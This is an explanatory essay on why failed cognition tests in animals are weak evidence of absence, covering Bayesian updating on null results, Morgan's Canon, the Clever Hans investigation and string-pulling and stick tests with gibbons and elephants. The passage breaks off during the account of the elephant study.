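# Why failing to find intelligence in an animal does not show that it is absent, and who bears the burden of proof

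## What a failed test can and cannot show

Comparative cognition, the study of how different species perceive, learn, remember and reason, has mostly focused on what animals can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* reports, for example, that kea, large parrots from New Zealand, solve problems by statistical inference and that Eurasian jays fall for magic tricks. But researchers have also concluded many times that a species lacks some mental ability, either because the animals failed a test for it or because nobody had a simple test to give them.

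Howard and Barron (2024), in *Understanding the limits to animal cognition*, argue that the limits of animal minds matter as much as their capacities, partly because knowing them would help to settle how cognition evolves. They say the field has done little work on these limits because researchers find it hard to infer a limit confidently from a null result or to tell a real limit from a badly designed experiment, and because journals prefer exciting positive findings.

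Nobody can observe a memory or an inference directly, so researchers use proxy tests, which are tasks whose outcome stands in for the ability. Western scrub jays, for example, hide food and dig it up later. A jay that remembers what it hid, and when, should stop looking for its worms once they have had time to rot, and in 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson reported that scrub jays do this. If the birds had kept digging for rotten worms, they might have forgotten when they hid them, but they might also never have learned how fast worms spoil, or have been too hungry to care. The task stands in for memory only if several assumptions hold, such as that the birds know how fast worms spoil. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, point out that psychologists who test humans evaluate whether their tests measure what they claim to measure,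 but that researchers have rarely done this for tasks given to other primates, or to most other animals.

A proxy test can produce a false positive, which credits an animal with an ability it lacks, or a false negative, which misses an ability it has. A stricter pass mark reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Requiring nine correct choices in ten will fail some capable animals, while requiring only six will pass some lucky guessers. Comparative psychologists have long worried more about false positives, and often express this concern through the rule known as Morgan's Canon. Schweinfurth and Frommen (2025), in *Beyond the null*, observe that the newer safeguards of open science lean the same way. Registering a study's methods and analysis in advance stops researchers from manipulating the data to get a positive finding, but it does not make an unsuitable test suitable.

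### Three ways of having no evidence

"There is no evidence that this species can do that" can describe three situations. There may be no valid test. For example, the scrub jay experiments bear on what a jay knows about its hidden food, but nobody has a behavioural task that would settle whether the jay also relives the moment of hiding, as a person might. A valid test may exist that nobody has run on the species, as is true of most species for most tests. Or researchers may have run the test and the animals failed.

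When no test for an ability exists, or nobody has run one, there is no result that should raise or lower anyone's estimate of that ability. People who lower it anyway are using an argument from ignorance, which concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true. Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied everyday argument, held that some arguments of this form are good. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) sets out his analysis, in which the reasoning works when we would have evidence for the claim if it were true. Someone who finds no bear tracks in fresh snow around a cabin can conclude that no bear came by, because a bear would have left tracks. A species that nobody has tested does not meet this condition, because we would have no evidence of the ability even if the animals had it.

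The primatologist Frans de Waal compared researchers who conclude that an animal lacks an ability to a walker who neither sees nor hears a woodpecker, which does not prove that the wood has none. In a newspaper column quoted in Tenofsky's *Intelligence Among Humans and Other Animals*, he found it puzzling that the study of animal cognition should have so long a history of declaring abilities absent after "just a few strolls through the forest". The walker does learn a little, unlike someone who stayed at home, because woodpeckers are sometimes noisy and in a wood full of them the walker would probably have noticed at least one. For this reason, the psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, classify the textbook examples of the argument as weak inductive arguments rather than unsound ones.

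The philosophers Eva and Hartmann note that standard Bayesian theory, the theory of how probabilities should change with evidence, has no canonical way of updating on the mere absence of relevant evidence. In practice, a lack of published tests on a species is sometimes informative, because someone may have run a test, found nothing and not published the result. In a survey of 210 researchers in the field, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, the median respondent expected to publish about 80% of the studies they had performed, and 29 respondents gave negative or uninteresting results as a reason for not publishing. So if an obvious test on a popular laboratory species has long been missing from the literature, a few failures may have gone unpublished, though this is unlikely for a species that hardly anyone studies.

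### How much a failure counts

When animals have taken a test and failed, there is something to update on, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the species has the ability divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and a probability of 75% is odds of 3. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(fail | ability) / P(fail | no ability)

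The prior and posterior odds are the odds that the animal has the ability, before and after the test. P(fail | ability) is the probability that an animal with the ability fails. It equals one minus the test's sensitivity, which is the probability that an animal with the ability passes, so a test with a sensitivity of 35% has a P(fail | ability) of 65%. If animals without the ability always fail, one failure multiplies the odds by 0.65, and someone who thought the animal had a 50% chance of having the ability should lower that to about 39%.

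This already casts doubt on the well-known slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised it, and many people who study animals repeat it. De Waal quoted it in an interview with Mirsky (2016), in *Different Minds*, after describing several abilities that researchers had wrongly denied to animals, and added, "That still holds I would say."

The maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false if taken literally, as Stephens proves from modest assumptions. He assumes that the hypothesis is not certain at the start, that a positive result is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and that the reasoner takes everything they know into account. Let E be a pass and H be the hypothesis that the species has the ability. If P(E | H) is greater than P(E | not H), then a fail, whose probability is one minus that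 of a pass, must be less likely under H than under not H. The ratio of these two probabilities of a fail is therefore below 1, and by Bayes' rule a fail lowers the odds of H. Averages give the same result. The probability you assign to H before a test is the average of the probabilities you would assign after a pass and after a fail, weighted by how likely each outcome is, so if a pass would raise it, a fail must lower it. It is therefore inconsistent to treat a pass as evidence of the ability but a fail as no evidence either way.

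The proof doesn't settle how strongly a failure counts against an ability, as Stephens notes, and most of what is right in the slogan concerns that amount. With a sensitivity of 1%, a single failure lowers the estimate only from 50% to 49.7%. The result also depends on how often animals without the ability pass, by luck or by some other route. If 35% of animals pass whether or not they have the ability, both groups fail equally often, and a failure shows nothing. One of Stephens's examples is close to the situation in many animal experiments. In it, a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin. Clean snow is then equally likely whether or not a bear came, so a person who knows about the friend should ignore it. A flaw that stops capable animals from passing a test makes their failures uninformative in the same way.

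Failed searches can be slow to build evidence that something is absent, as a search for the ivory-billed woodpecker shows. This large American bird may be extinct. After a disputed report of its rediscovery, observers spent the winters of 2004–05 and 2005–06 intensively searching two tracts of Arkansas forest, 29,200 hectares in all. In *When is an “Extinct” Species Really Extinct?*, Scott, Ramsey and colleagues (2008) calculated what the search would show if none of the reported sightings was genuine. Observers effectively covered about half of the ground each winter, which gave them a roughly 75% chance of spotting a single surviving bird over the two years, and about 95% if there were two. The calculation started with a 50% probability that the birds were gone from each tract, and two winters without a genuine sighting raised it to 70% in one and 75% in the other. The search would almost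 certainly have found a larger population, but it could have missed one or two birds, and any surviving population was most likely to be very small.

The same team also examined a six-year survey of Hawaiian forest birds that used 9,940 counting stations. For most of the missing species they considered, the survey effort was ten to a hundred times too small to declare the bird extinct with high confidence. Ornithologists know roughly how far away they can detect a woodpecker, but comparative psychologists seldom know how sensitive their tests are, because measuring that would take a group of animals already known to have the ability.

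### Why a capable animal fails

Researchers surveyed in *The hidden side of animal cognition research* (Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton, 2021) repeatedly said that negative results are hard to interpret because an animal may fail for many reasons. The usual reasons fall into six categories.

- Perception: many fish see ultraviolet light and signal with it, so a visual test that a human designs without ultraviolet may leave out the cue the fish relies on.
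- Body: the animal may be unable to work the apparatus easily, as happened with gibbons whose hands suit hanging from branches better than picking up strings.
- Motivation: de Waal told Mirsky about two young chimpanzees who made correct choices by touch for 10 or 20 trials and then wanted to play, so that they scored below monkeys who would work through 100 or 200.
- Understanding of the task: sticklebacks and minnows do better or worse at finding their way depending on how complicated the task is, and an elaborate maze can make a fish look as though it cannot navigate.
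- Sample: the animals may be too few or untypical, and one comparison of working memory in primates found that members of the same species performed differently at different sites.
- Setting: carrion crows and ravens are more likely to take part in a task, and to succeed at it, with an experimenter they know.

Apart from the gibbons and the chimpanzees, these examples come from Schweinfurth and Frommen, who give many more.

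Testing more animals helps when the cause of failure varies between individuals, but not when it affects all of them. Boredom and shyness affect some animals more than others, so a larger group will probably include a few that are neither bored nor shy. A missing ultraviolet cue affects every member of the species. A laboratory's routines affect every animal housed there, but a second laboratory with different routines could expose the problem.

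### Ten animals that all fail

Suppose researchers start with a 50% prior probability, or prior odds of 1, that a species has a certain ability. Animals without the ability never pass the test. If the test suits the species, 35% of animals with the ability pass. Ten animals take the test and all fail.

If the test certainly suits the species and each animal's result is independent of the others', the probability that ten capable animals all fail is 0.65^10, or about 0.013. Ten animals without the ability all fail with probability 1. Ten failures therefore lower the odds of the ability from 1 to 0.013, and its probability from 50% to about 1%. On these assumptions, this result is very strong evidence that the ability is absent, even though a single capable animal would probably fail the test.

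Now suppose there is a 50% chance that no animal of the species can pass the test, whether or not it has the ability, perhaps because the animals cannot see the cue. The probability that ten capable animals all fail becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.013, or about 0.507. The odds that the species has the ability then fall only to 0.507, which is a probability of about 34%.

An obvious response is to test more animals. The table gives the probability that the species has the ability when every animal tested fails, for samples of 1, 10 and 100 animals.

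| Chance that the test is unsuitable for the species | 1 animal | 10 animals | 100 animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | 1% | below 0.1% |
| 10% | 41% | 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 45% | 34% | 33% |

Ninety more failures lower the estimate in the bottom row by less than one percentage point. That estimate can never fall below one third, however many animals are tested, because every animal would fail an unsuitable test, whether or not the species had the ability. A larger sample does help when the test merely has low sensitivity, so that each capable animal has its own small chance of passing. Suppose a test certainly suits the species, but only 5% of capable animals pass it. Ten failures leave the probability that the species has the ability at 37%, much the same as in the bottom row, but a hundred failures leave it below 1%. A researcher could not tell from the first ten results alone which of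 these two situations they were in.

The ten failures also make it more likely that the test is unsuitable for the species. If that probability starts at 50%, it rises to about 66%, while the probability of the ability falls to 34%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general problem that when a result conflicts with a hypothesis, researchers may not know whether to reject the hypothesis or one of the background assumptions behind the test. Defenders of an animal's intelligence can therefore always blame the test. But given these numbers, anyone who still thinks that the species has the ability must also think it about 99% likely that the test was unsuitable, a claim that other researchers can investigate.

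Researchers can check whether a test suits an animal by adding a positive control, a condition designed to show that the animal can perceive what the test requires, wants the reward, and can physically respond. Suppose animals would pass the control 90% of the time if the test suited them and 10% of the time if it did not. If they pass, the odds that the test is unsuitable fall from even to 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. The probability that ten capable animals all fail is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.013, or about 0.11. This lowers the probability of the ability from 34% to about 10%, a reduction that testing ninety more animals without the control could not achieve.

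Schweinfurth and Frommen illustrate the method with a study of magpies, which have a reputation for stealing shiny things. The researchers offered shiny objects to magpies in captivity and in the wild, and none of the birds was attracted to them. The birds readily picked up food lying next to the objects, so it is unlikely that they had not noticed the objects or were too wary to come near. This makes the negative finding fairly convincing.

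A test of reasoning needs more from its controls than the magpie study, which tested a preference, because an animal can see the apparatus and want the food without understanding how one leads to the other. Schweinfurth and Frommen recommend separate trials to check for this understanding, and they cite an experiment in which chimpanzees could use a device to provide food for one another. Only the chimpanzees who had passed such checks returned favours. Without the checks, the others' failures could easily have been mistaken for evidence that chimpanzees do not reciprocate. Even good controls leave some doubt, since they cannot include the step of the task that requires the ability itself, and a fault in that step would go unnoticed. The 10% in the example allows for such a fault. The 50% prior is also an assumption, and researchers disagree about which hypothesis about an animal should be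 the default. Someone who had been 90% confident of the ability would still be about 50% confident after the same ten failures and the same successful control.

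## Clever Hans and the rule known as Morgan's Canon

For most of the past century, comparative psychologists have presumed that an animal lacks a complex mental ability until someone shows that it has one. The first evolutionary naturalists to study animal minds tended to lean the other way. Darwin's theory suggested that human minds had developed gradually from animal ones, so they expected to find some human reasoning in other species. In 1882 Darwin's protégé George Romanes published *Animal Intelligence*, which surveyed the evidence from amoebae to great apes. Most of this evidence was anecdotes, some his own and the rest from scientific publications or people who wrote to him.

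These reports often mixed what a witness saw with how the witness interpreted it. A Mrs Hutton reported seeing ants bury other ants, and said they had killed some for running off without doing their share of the digging. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, argues that Romanes used her story only as evidence that ants bury their dead, but Romanes usually printed such explanations without rejecting them. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan objected to this mixing in 1886. One of his examples was an orangutan that untied three knots in a rope that had been too short to reach a key. The witness wrote that the animal had recognised "the nature of the obstacle to his desires". According to Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, in *Building a science of animal minds*, Morgan's complaint was that the witness had seen the untying but only inferred the recognising, and another witness might not have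 drawn that inference.

At that time Morgan doubted that a science of animal minds was possible, because we can check our guesses about another person's thoughts by asking, but we cannot ask an animal. By 1890 he had changed his mind, and his main disagreement with Romanes was about what counts as reason. Romanes tended to treat any learning from individual experience as a sign of it. Morgan thought that much of this learning needed only the ability to link events with each other, or actions with their results, which psychologists now call associative learning. When a dog learns to allow for the current as it swims across a river, Romanes would say that it understands how the current carries a swimmer downstream. Morgan pointed out that it might only have learned that it lands in mud if it enters at one spot and somewhere better if it enters further upstream. He called this kind of learning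 "intelligence" and kept the word "reason" for abstract, conceptual thought.

Morgan's best-known example was his own dog Tony, a fox terrier who let himself out of the garden by lifting the latch of an iron gate with his head. Futility Closet's *Using One's Head* (2015) quotes a passage in which Morgan imagines the reasoning an observer might credit to the dog, that the latch holds the gate and lifting it will set the gate free. Romanes had credited latch-opening cats with this sort of mechanical understanding. Morgan, however, had watched from a window above the garden when the trick began. He saw Tony run up and down a low wall and push his head out between the bars in one place after another, until he happened to lift the latch and the gate swung open by its own weight. Tony then gradually learned to do it on purpose.

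Someone who saw only the finished trick could not have told whether Tony understood the latch or had learned a lucky movement, because the dog would have opened the gate either way. Morgan had watched from a window as Tony learned the trick, and what he saw left no reason to credit the dog with understanding. But it did not prove that Tony never came to understand the latch.

### The rule that Morgan wrote

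In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Morgan wrote that "in no case may we interpret an action" as the outcome of "a higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the outcome of "one which stands lower in the psychological scale". He called this a principle, and others soon named it Morgan's Canon. In Tony's case, the lower faculty is associative learning and the higher one is reason. According to Radick (2000), the canon puts the burden of proof on those who claim that animals have what Morgan called reason, because researchers presume that animals lack it until someone shows otherwise.

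Morgan expected readers to call the rule ungenerous. They would ask why we should not explain animals' behaviour by higher motives, as we readily do with our neighbours. According to Thomas, Morgan replied that we have good grounds for knowing that our neighbours have both higher and lower faculties. If we had equally good grounds for knowing this about animals, he said, the scientific problem would already be solved.

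Morgan also expected the objection that reason is often the simpler explanation. He agreed that it often seems simpler, but replied that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Divine creation is a simpler account of living things than evolution, and an earthquake is a simpler account of the canyon of the Colorado than a river wearing away rock for ages. Similarly, a flash of insight would explain how Tony opened the gate more simply than Morgan's account, which needs many failed attempts, a lucky accident and some gradual learning.

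In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, Morgan readily said that animals reason if the word means only adapting to circumstances by profiting from experience. In his stricter sense, he concluded that "the probabilities are that animals do not reason". On the book's last page he added that he denied them reason "in no dogmatic spirit", because there was not yet enough evidence that they had it. But this lack of evidence did little to make animal reason improbable, because by 1894 hardly anyone had run an experiment that could have revealed it. Morgan had an evolutionary argument that may help support his conclusion, but many psychologists adopted his rule without it.

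### A horse that answered questions

Ten years later, a horse in Berlin seemed to provide the evidence that Morgan had found lacking. Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had spent four years teaching his horse Hans with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters, rewarding him with bread and carrots. He showed Hans to visitors in a courtyard every day and never charged a fee. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot or moving his head. When asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine and then ten. Pfungst, the Berlin psychologist who solved the case, reports in *Clever Hans* (1911) that Hans also gave the factors of 28, spelled words in numbers, told the time, named the day of the week for any date and picked the wrong note out of a chord. Experienced educators put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14.

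Trickery, the obvious explanation, did not fit the facts well. Carl Georg Schillings, a zoologist who had travelled in Africa, came to the courtyard as a sceptic and found that Hans answered him even when von Osten was away. Hans often gave wrong answers when the questioner did not know the right one, and his admirers said this was because he sensed the person's ignorance and lost respect for them.

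In September 1904 thirteen men examined Hans, among them a circus manager, the director of Berlin's zoo and Carl Stumpf, who directed the university's Psychological Institute. They set out to learn only whether anyone was giving the horse deliberate signals. Different members watched von Osten's head, his eyes and each hand, and they saw no signals. Their report ruled out tricks, and also unintentional signals of any familiar kind. Many people took this to mean that experts had declared Hans could think, but the report did not say so. Stumpf himself suspected some unknown signal, perhaps a faint whisper through the nose. He did not expect a movement, because he could not believe a horse would see something a circus manager had missed, and people who claimed to know horses had told him that horses have poor eyesight.

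### Questioners who did not know the answer

Stumpf began a longer investigation in October, with Pfungst running the experiments. They put up a canvas tent in the courtyard to keep out distractions, and Pfungst made friends with Hans until the horse answered him as readily as it answered von Osten. The basic test was to ask Hans questions when nobody present knew the answer. In the reading test, for example, Hans saw a number on a card that no human in the tent could see. In the addition test, von Osten whispered one number to Hans and Pfungst whispered another, so only the horse had heard both. Pfungst alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner did know the answer. Hans failed when nobody knew the answer, but tiredness, a bad mood or strange surroundings could not explain the failures, because he answered correctly a minute later when the questioner knew.

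| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% correct of 42 | 8% correct of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 100% of 14 | 0% of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 94% of 31 | 10% of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 100% of 8 | 0% of 8 |

When the questioner did not know the answer, Hans did best at naming the day of the week on which a date fell. He got 4 of 14 right, but his groom was standing nearby and, by his own account, knew those four answers. When Pfungst chose more distant dates, "both man and beast were hopelessly lost". The groom could influence Hans because Hans was used to taking food from him, but most bystanders could not. On one occasion, twenty people who knew the answers watched while Pfungst, who did not, asked the questions, and Hans got 2 of 21 right. Pfungst concluded that nobody present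 should know the answer during such tests.

These results showed that Hans depended on someone else, but not how. Pfungst put large blinders on him so that he could hear the questioner but not see him. Hans fought to see past them, so Pfungst sorted the 102 trials by whether he had succeeded. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner, 6% of the 35 in which he certainly did not, and 18% of the 11 in which Pfungst could not tell.

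An earlier test with smaller blinders shows how much the sorting of trials mattered. Von Osten had cut the straps because he thought they worried the horse, and Hans could sometimes see around the blinders. In 39 of the 108 trials it was unclear whether he had seen the questioner, and he answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see. By that count, Hans was right about half the time without seeing the questioner, which made it appear that he didn't need to see to answer.

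Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions that a person merely thought, and he tested this by holding his own nose and mouth shut or by putting lined ear-muffs on the horse. Under these conditions, 19 of 20 answers were wrong. When he thought the sound could get through, all 28 answers were right. Pfungst repeated the tests and found that Hans answered some questions correctly when he supposedly could not hear, and did just as well when Pfungst asked no question at all. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Presumably von Osten's body gave the right signal only when he expected Hans to succeed.

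Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and body slightly forward to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten raised his head with a tiny jerk, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners did the same, including Pfungst, who had not known he was doing it. To check that the jerk came first, two observers with stopwatches timed the movements of the questioner's head and the horse's foot. The timings for Pfungst and Schillings mostly showed the jerk coming first. Those for von Osten, whose movements were the slightest, were less clear, and eight that Stumpf took early on all put the horse's movement first, though later timings improved with practice.

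Stronger evidence came when Pfungst made the movements on purpose. If he stood upright, Hans did nothing, whatever the question. If he bent forward to write a note, Hans started tapping without being asked anything. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for three plus four but did not move until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind had similar results.

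The signals also explained some behavior that had looked like thought. Hans tapped faster when the answer was a large number, and admirers supposed he wanted to get a long job over with. Pfungst showed that questioners bent further forward for large numbers and that Hans tapped faster the further they bent. Sometimes Hans seemed about to make one tap too many and then change his mind. This happened when the questioner's jerk came slightly late, while the horse's foot was already on its way down.

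In the laboratory, Pfungst played the role of the horse himself. He asked 25 people to stand beside him and think of a number, then tapped with his hand until he saw a movement he took as a sign to stop. All but two made such a movement, usually of less than a millimetre, and none of them worked out what he was looking for.

### What Hans could and could not do

Thousands of people had watched Hans pass, but this was a false positive, because a horse that could not add would have passed too. Suppose that a horse that can add answers correctly 90% of the time, whoever asks. A horse that cannot add but reads the questioner's movements will also be right about 90% of the time when the questioner knows the answer. A correct answer then leaves the odds that the horse can add unchanged, however many demonstrations it gives and however many people watch. When the questioner does not know the answer,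 a horse that only reads movements will be right perhaps 10% of the time, so each correct answer multiplies the odds that the horse can add by nine, and each wrong one divides them by nine. When Hans was tested this way, he got 3 sums right and 28 wrong.

A test is blind when the people who could influence the result do not know the correct answer. Blind trials alone would not have satisfied Hans's admirers, who could still say that he scorned questioners who did not know the answer. Pfungst's alternating trials do not rule this out, because they differed in whether the questioner knew the answer. His trials with deliberate signals do rule it out, because Pfungst knew that three plus four is seven and Hans still tapped 14.

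Pfungst's results also show why a rule such as the Canon is not enough by itself. Under the Canon, researchers should prefer a lower explanation if one will do, but in September 1904 thirteen observers could not think of one that fitted what they saw, and they needed an experiment to find it.

Stumpf and Pfungst drew different conclusions from Hans about animal thought. Stumpf wrote in December 1904 that if four years of such patient and skilful teaching had produced no trace of conceptual thought, this supported the old philosophical view that animals, at least up to the hoofed mammals, are incapable of it. Pfungst, more cautiously, said that Hans had not provided the proof of animal thought that many had hoped for, but that a domesticated horse kept alone in a narrow yard could not simply stand for animals in general. He would not rule out traces of conceptual thought in the species closest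 to humans, and he added that nobody had yet suggested a suitable way to look for it.

Pfungst's caution seems right, and there is another reason for it. Hans got his carrots by watching his teacher, so he never needed to learn to count. His four years of lessons are therefore weak evidence about what a horse could learn if watching the teacher didn't work. Pfungst's experiments establish that Hans could not do arithmetic, but not whether another horse, taught differently, could learn to count a few objects.

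They also revealed an ability that nobody had set out to test. Hans responded reliably to movements of a person's head from up to three and a half metres away, about three tenths of a second after they occurred. The movements were so slight that people who knew the horse well and were looking for signals did not see them. Experts had underestimated Hans's eyesight because horses were supposed to see poorly, although the public had overestimated him in another respect. Pfungst concluded that Hans perceived movement far better than the average person.

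### What Morgan meant

The story of Hans fits the Canon well, and together they encouraged psychologists to be strict about claims that animals are clever. But scholars disagree about what the Canon was meant to guard against.

Many psychologists have read Morgan's Canon as a rule of parsimony, which tells researchers to prefer the simplest explanation. Edwin Boring's widely read *History of Experimental Psychology* (1929) presented it as the law of parsimony applied to animals and linked it to Ockham's razor. Thomas thinks this is clearly a misreading, and Morgan's remarks about earthquakes and divine creation are hard to explain unless he is right. Modern researchers may still have good reasons to prefer simple explanations, but they can't take those reasons from Morgan.

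Boring also described Morgan's work as a reaction against Romanes and his anthropomorphism, or attributing human mental traits to animals. Thomas rejects this too. Morgan thought psychologists could interpret animal behaviour only by first examining their own minds and then reasoning by analogy, which made some comparison with humans unavoidable. When Romanes died in 1894, Morgan praised his patient collection and careful discussion of data. The historian Alan Costall goes further and sees the *Introduction* as a concession to Romanes, and the Canon as a way to make his method more rigorous.

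Fitzpatrick and Goodrich argue that Morgan changed his position twice. He was sceptical at first, then moved towards Romanes's approach, and after 1890 turned from collecting anecdotes to doing experiments, especially on how behaviour develops in young animals. On their account, the Canon belongs to this experimental programme. This seems to fit the evidence better than either a revolt against Romanes or a full reconciliation, since Morgan could admire Romanes as a friend and a pioneer and still want better evidence than Romanes had collected. The story of Tony is also an anecdote, but in this case the observer saw how the behaviour began.

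Another explanation concerns language. In an 1882 letter to *Nature*, Morgan argued that abstract ideas come from the use of words, so no animal could have them. According to Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, Radick thinks the Canon turned this belief into a rule of method. If so, the Canon was not a neutral starting point, because it rested on the belief that reason requires language. That belief gives grounds for thinking a reasoning dog very improbable, but anyone who doubts it needs another justification for the rule.

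Morgan offered an evolutionary one in the *Introduction*. Higher faculties evolve from lower ones, he wrote, and in some animals they may not yet have done so, which means that we should not assume them without good reason. Philosophers have generally thought his argument for the Canon fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, disagree. They trace it to two assumptions: that an organism with a higher mental faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage. With associative learning as the lower faculty and reason as the higher one, the argument runs roughly like this:

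1. Every animal that has reason also has associative learning, though an animal may have associative learning without reason.
2. Suppose that associative learning is enough to produce some behaviour, such as opening a gate. Then animals that have both faculties and animals that have only associative learning can all behave in this way.
3. The behaviour therefore gives us no grounds for adding reason to what we already attribute to the animal.
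4. Reason evolves in a species only if it gives the animals some benefit that associative learning did not already provide.
5. Behaviour that associative learning fully explains cannot be that benefit. Anyone who credits the species with reason should therefore point to something else that it does, and until someone can, we should not postulate reason.

The first assumption matters because it means both sides accept that the animal has associative learning. If an animal could reason without it, there would be two rival explanations for the open gate, and the argument would favour neither.

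The first three steps show only that the open gate is no evidence for reason, which leaves the odds that the animal has reason unchanged. The second assumption, that reason must have brought some benefit, allows a stronger conclusion. If it is true, a species that has reason should show the benefit somewhere in its life, so a thorough search that finds nothing is evidence against reason. For most species, though, few people have looked in the situations where reason would help.

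The benefit of reason might also be easy to miss. An animal that understood latches might open the same gate as Tony but learn to do so on its first attempt, and an observer who saw only the finished behaviour would wrongly conclude that reason added nothing. A faculty could also evolve as a by-product of some other change, without bringing an advantage of its own, in which case the second assumption would be false. Clatterbuck and Sober say that their main goal is to show where the argument belongs in Morgan's wider thinking, not to defend it or the Canon. The argument's conclusion is only as secure as these assumptions about evolution.

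### What researchers think of the Canon today

Philosophers have criticised the Canon heavily in recent decades, and some want to abandon it, but most people who study animals still accept it in some form. *The hidden side of animal cognition research* reports a survey of 210 researchers, over 70% of whom endorsed the Canon as a useful principle, many with caveats in their written comments. In January 2021 the survey team wrote to people who had recently published in six journals of the field, and about a fifth of those who received the invitation completed the questionnaire.

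The researchers read a milder version of Morgan's Canon than the one from 1894. Under it, they were to avoid a higher explanation if a lower one could "fairly" account for the behaviour, which leaves room to argue that a strained explanation based on associative learning is not a fair one. They worried about bias in their field but less about bias in their own work. Von Osten, who was sincere and sure of his results, would probably also have worried less about his own bias than about other people's.

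*Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today* (2025), by Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues, surveyed more than 200 comparative psychologists, who did not appear to understand the Canon as a rule for preferring associative explanations. Many writers turn it into such a rule by treating associative learning as "lower" and everything they call cognitive as "higher". *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), a commentary on the survey, concludes that researchers still value the Canon but apply it more flexibly and less dogmatically than in the past. The comparison with the past is an impression, however, because there is no survey of earlier generations.

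The two surveys are also not clearly independent. Benjamin Farrar worked on both, and each sampled a fairly small field, so some researchers may well have answered both. The fact that both surveys found the Canon remains popular is therefore weaker confirmation than two separate groups of respondents would provide.

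## Gibbons, elephants and tests that did not suit the body

Gibbons, the small tree-living apes of southern Asia, failed tests of problem solving because they had trouble picking up a piece of string. Their failure was poor evidence about their problem solving, just as Clever Hans's success on arithmetic tests was poor evidence that he could do arithmetic. A test can also be unsuited to an animal's senses, interests or social life, but a mismatch with its body is the easiest to see.

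In the string-pulling test, an experimenter ties food to the far end of a string and leaves the near end within the animal's reach. Harder versions use several strings, only one of which leads to food. Jacobs and Osvath (2015), in *The string-pulling paradigm in comparative psychology*, found that researchers had tried the test on more than 160 species of birds and mammals.

De Waal told Mirsky that gibbons did nothing when faced with the strings, and that researchers declared them less intelligent than other primates. Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart* instead describes the task as raking in a banana with a thin stick, which chimpanzees and some monkeys did quickly. In both accounts, the gibbons failed because of their hands. Gibbons travel by swinging from branch to branch, and their long, hook-like fingers are good for hanging but poor at picking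 a string or a stick off a flat surface.

In 1967 Benjamin Beck raised the ends of the strings off the table so that gibbons could grasp them. He tested four gibbons, three white-handed and one pileated, each alone and after at least 20 hours without food. In the easiest problem, a string led straight to a piece of banana, and the gibbons took about nine seconds on average to pull it in. In a harder one, the string ran at an angle from a peg, and the gibbon had to swing it round until the food came within reach. Three of the four managed this. In the hardest, one end of the string was tied to the cage and the rest ran out around a peg and back. Pulling the loose end did nothing, while pulling the tied end moved the banana further away before it cleared the peg and came closer. All four gibbons solved this problem, in 94 seconds on average. Beck thought they did at least as well as the psychologist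 Wolfgang Köhler's famous chimpanzees had on similar problems.

Beck used raised strings throughout, so he did not show the same gibbons failing with flat strings and passing with raised ones. The case against flat strings relies on the shape of the gibbon's hand and a comparison with earlier studies. It is still a good case, and it means we cannot infer from the earlier failures what gibbons understand.

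It is less clear how much Beck's gibbons understood. They pulled in strings that had no food attached, and when a loose piece of food lay closer than the one on the string, they often reached for the loose piece. Beck attributed the empty pulls to an interest in string, which the gibbons often kept handling after eating. In 11 of the 12 solutions to the hardest problem, the gibbon began by pulling the wrong end, often repeatedly. It then did something else for a while, and in 8 of the 12 it went straight to the right end when it came back. Beck suggested that this might be insight, a sudden solution reached without trial and error. But the gibbons could also have learned from their failed pulls, and solving the problem once did not enable them to solve it immediately the next time.

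Gibbons can also use a rake when the test suits them. Mootnick, Anderson and Cunningham (2006), in *Object manipulation to obtain a food reward in hoolock gibbons, Bunopithecus hoolock*, gave hoolock gibbons a rake that they only had to pull to get food. The first time they saw it, the gibbons brought in the food in under 90 seconds, without specific training. Liebal (2012) notes that the few studies behind gibbons' reputation for limited abilities often had unmotivated animals, unsuitable apparatus or very small samples.

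### A stick in the trunk

Elephants have large brains and long memories, and they use tools, mostly to look after their skin. Yet they had done badly on tests of insight. Some researchers attributed this to elephants' neurons, which are larger and less densely packed than those of primates and might therefore process information more slowly.

Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011), in *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, blamed the tests instead. They worked with three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington: Ambika (61), Shanthi (33) and Shanthi's son Kandula (7). They first put fruit out of reach beyond the bars of the indoor enclosure and gave the elephants bamboo sticks. None tried to reach the fruit with a stick, although they used the sticks to scratch themselves, beat the walls and floor, and pry at the doors.

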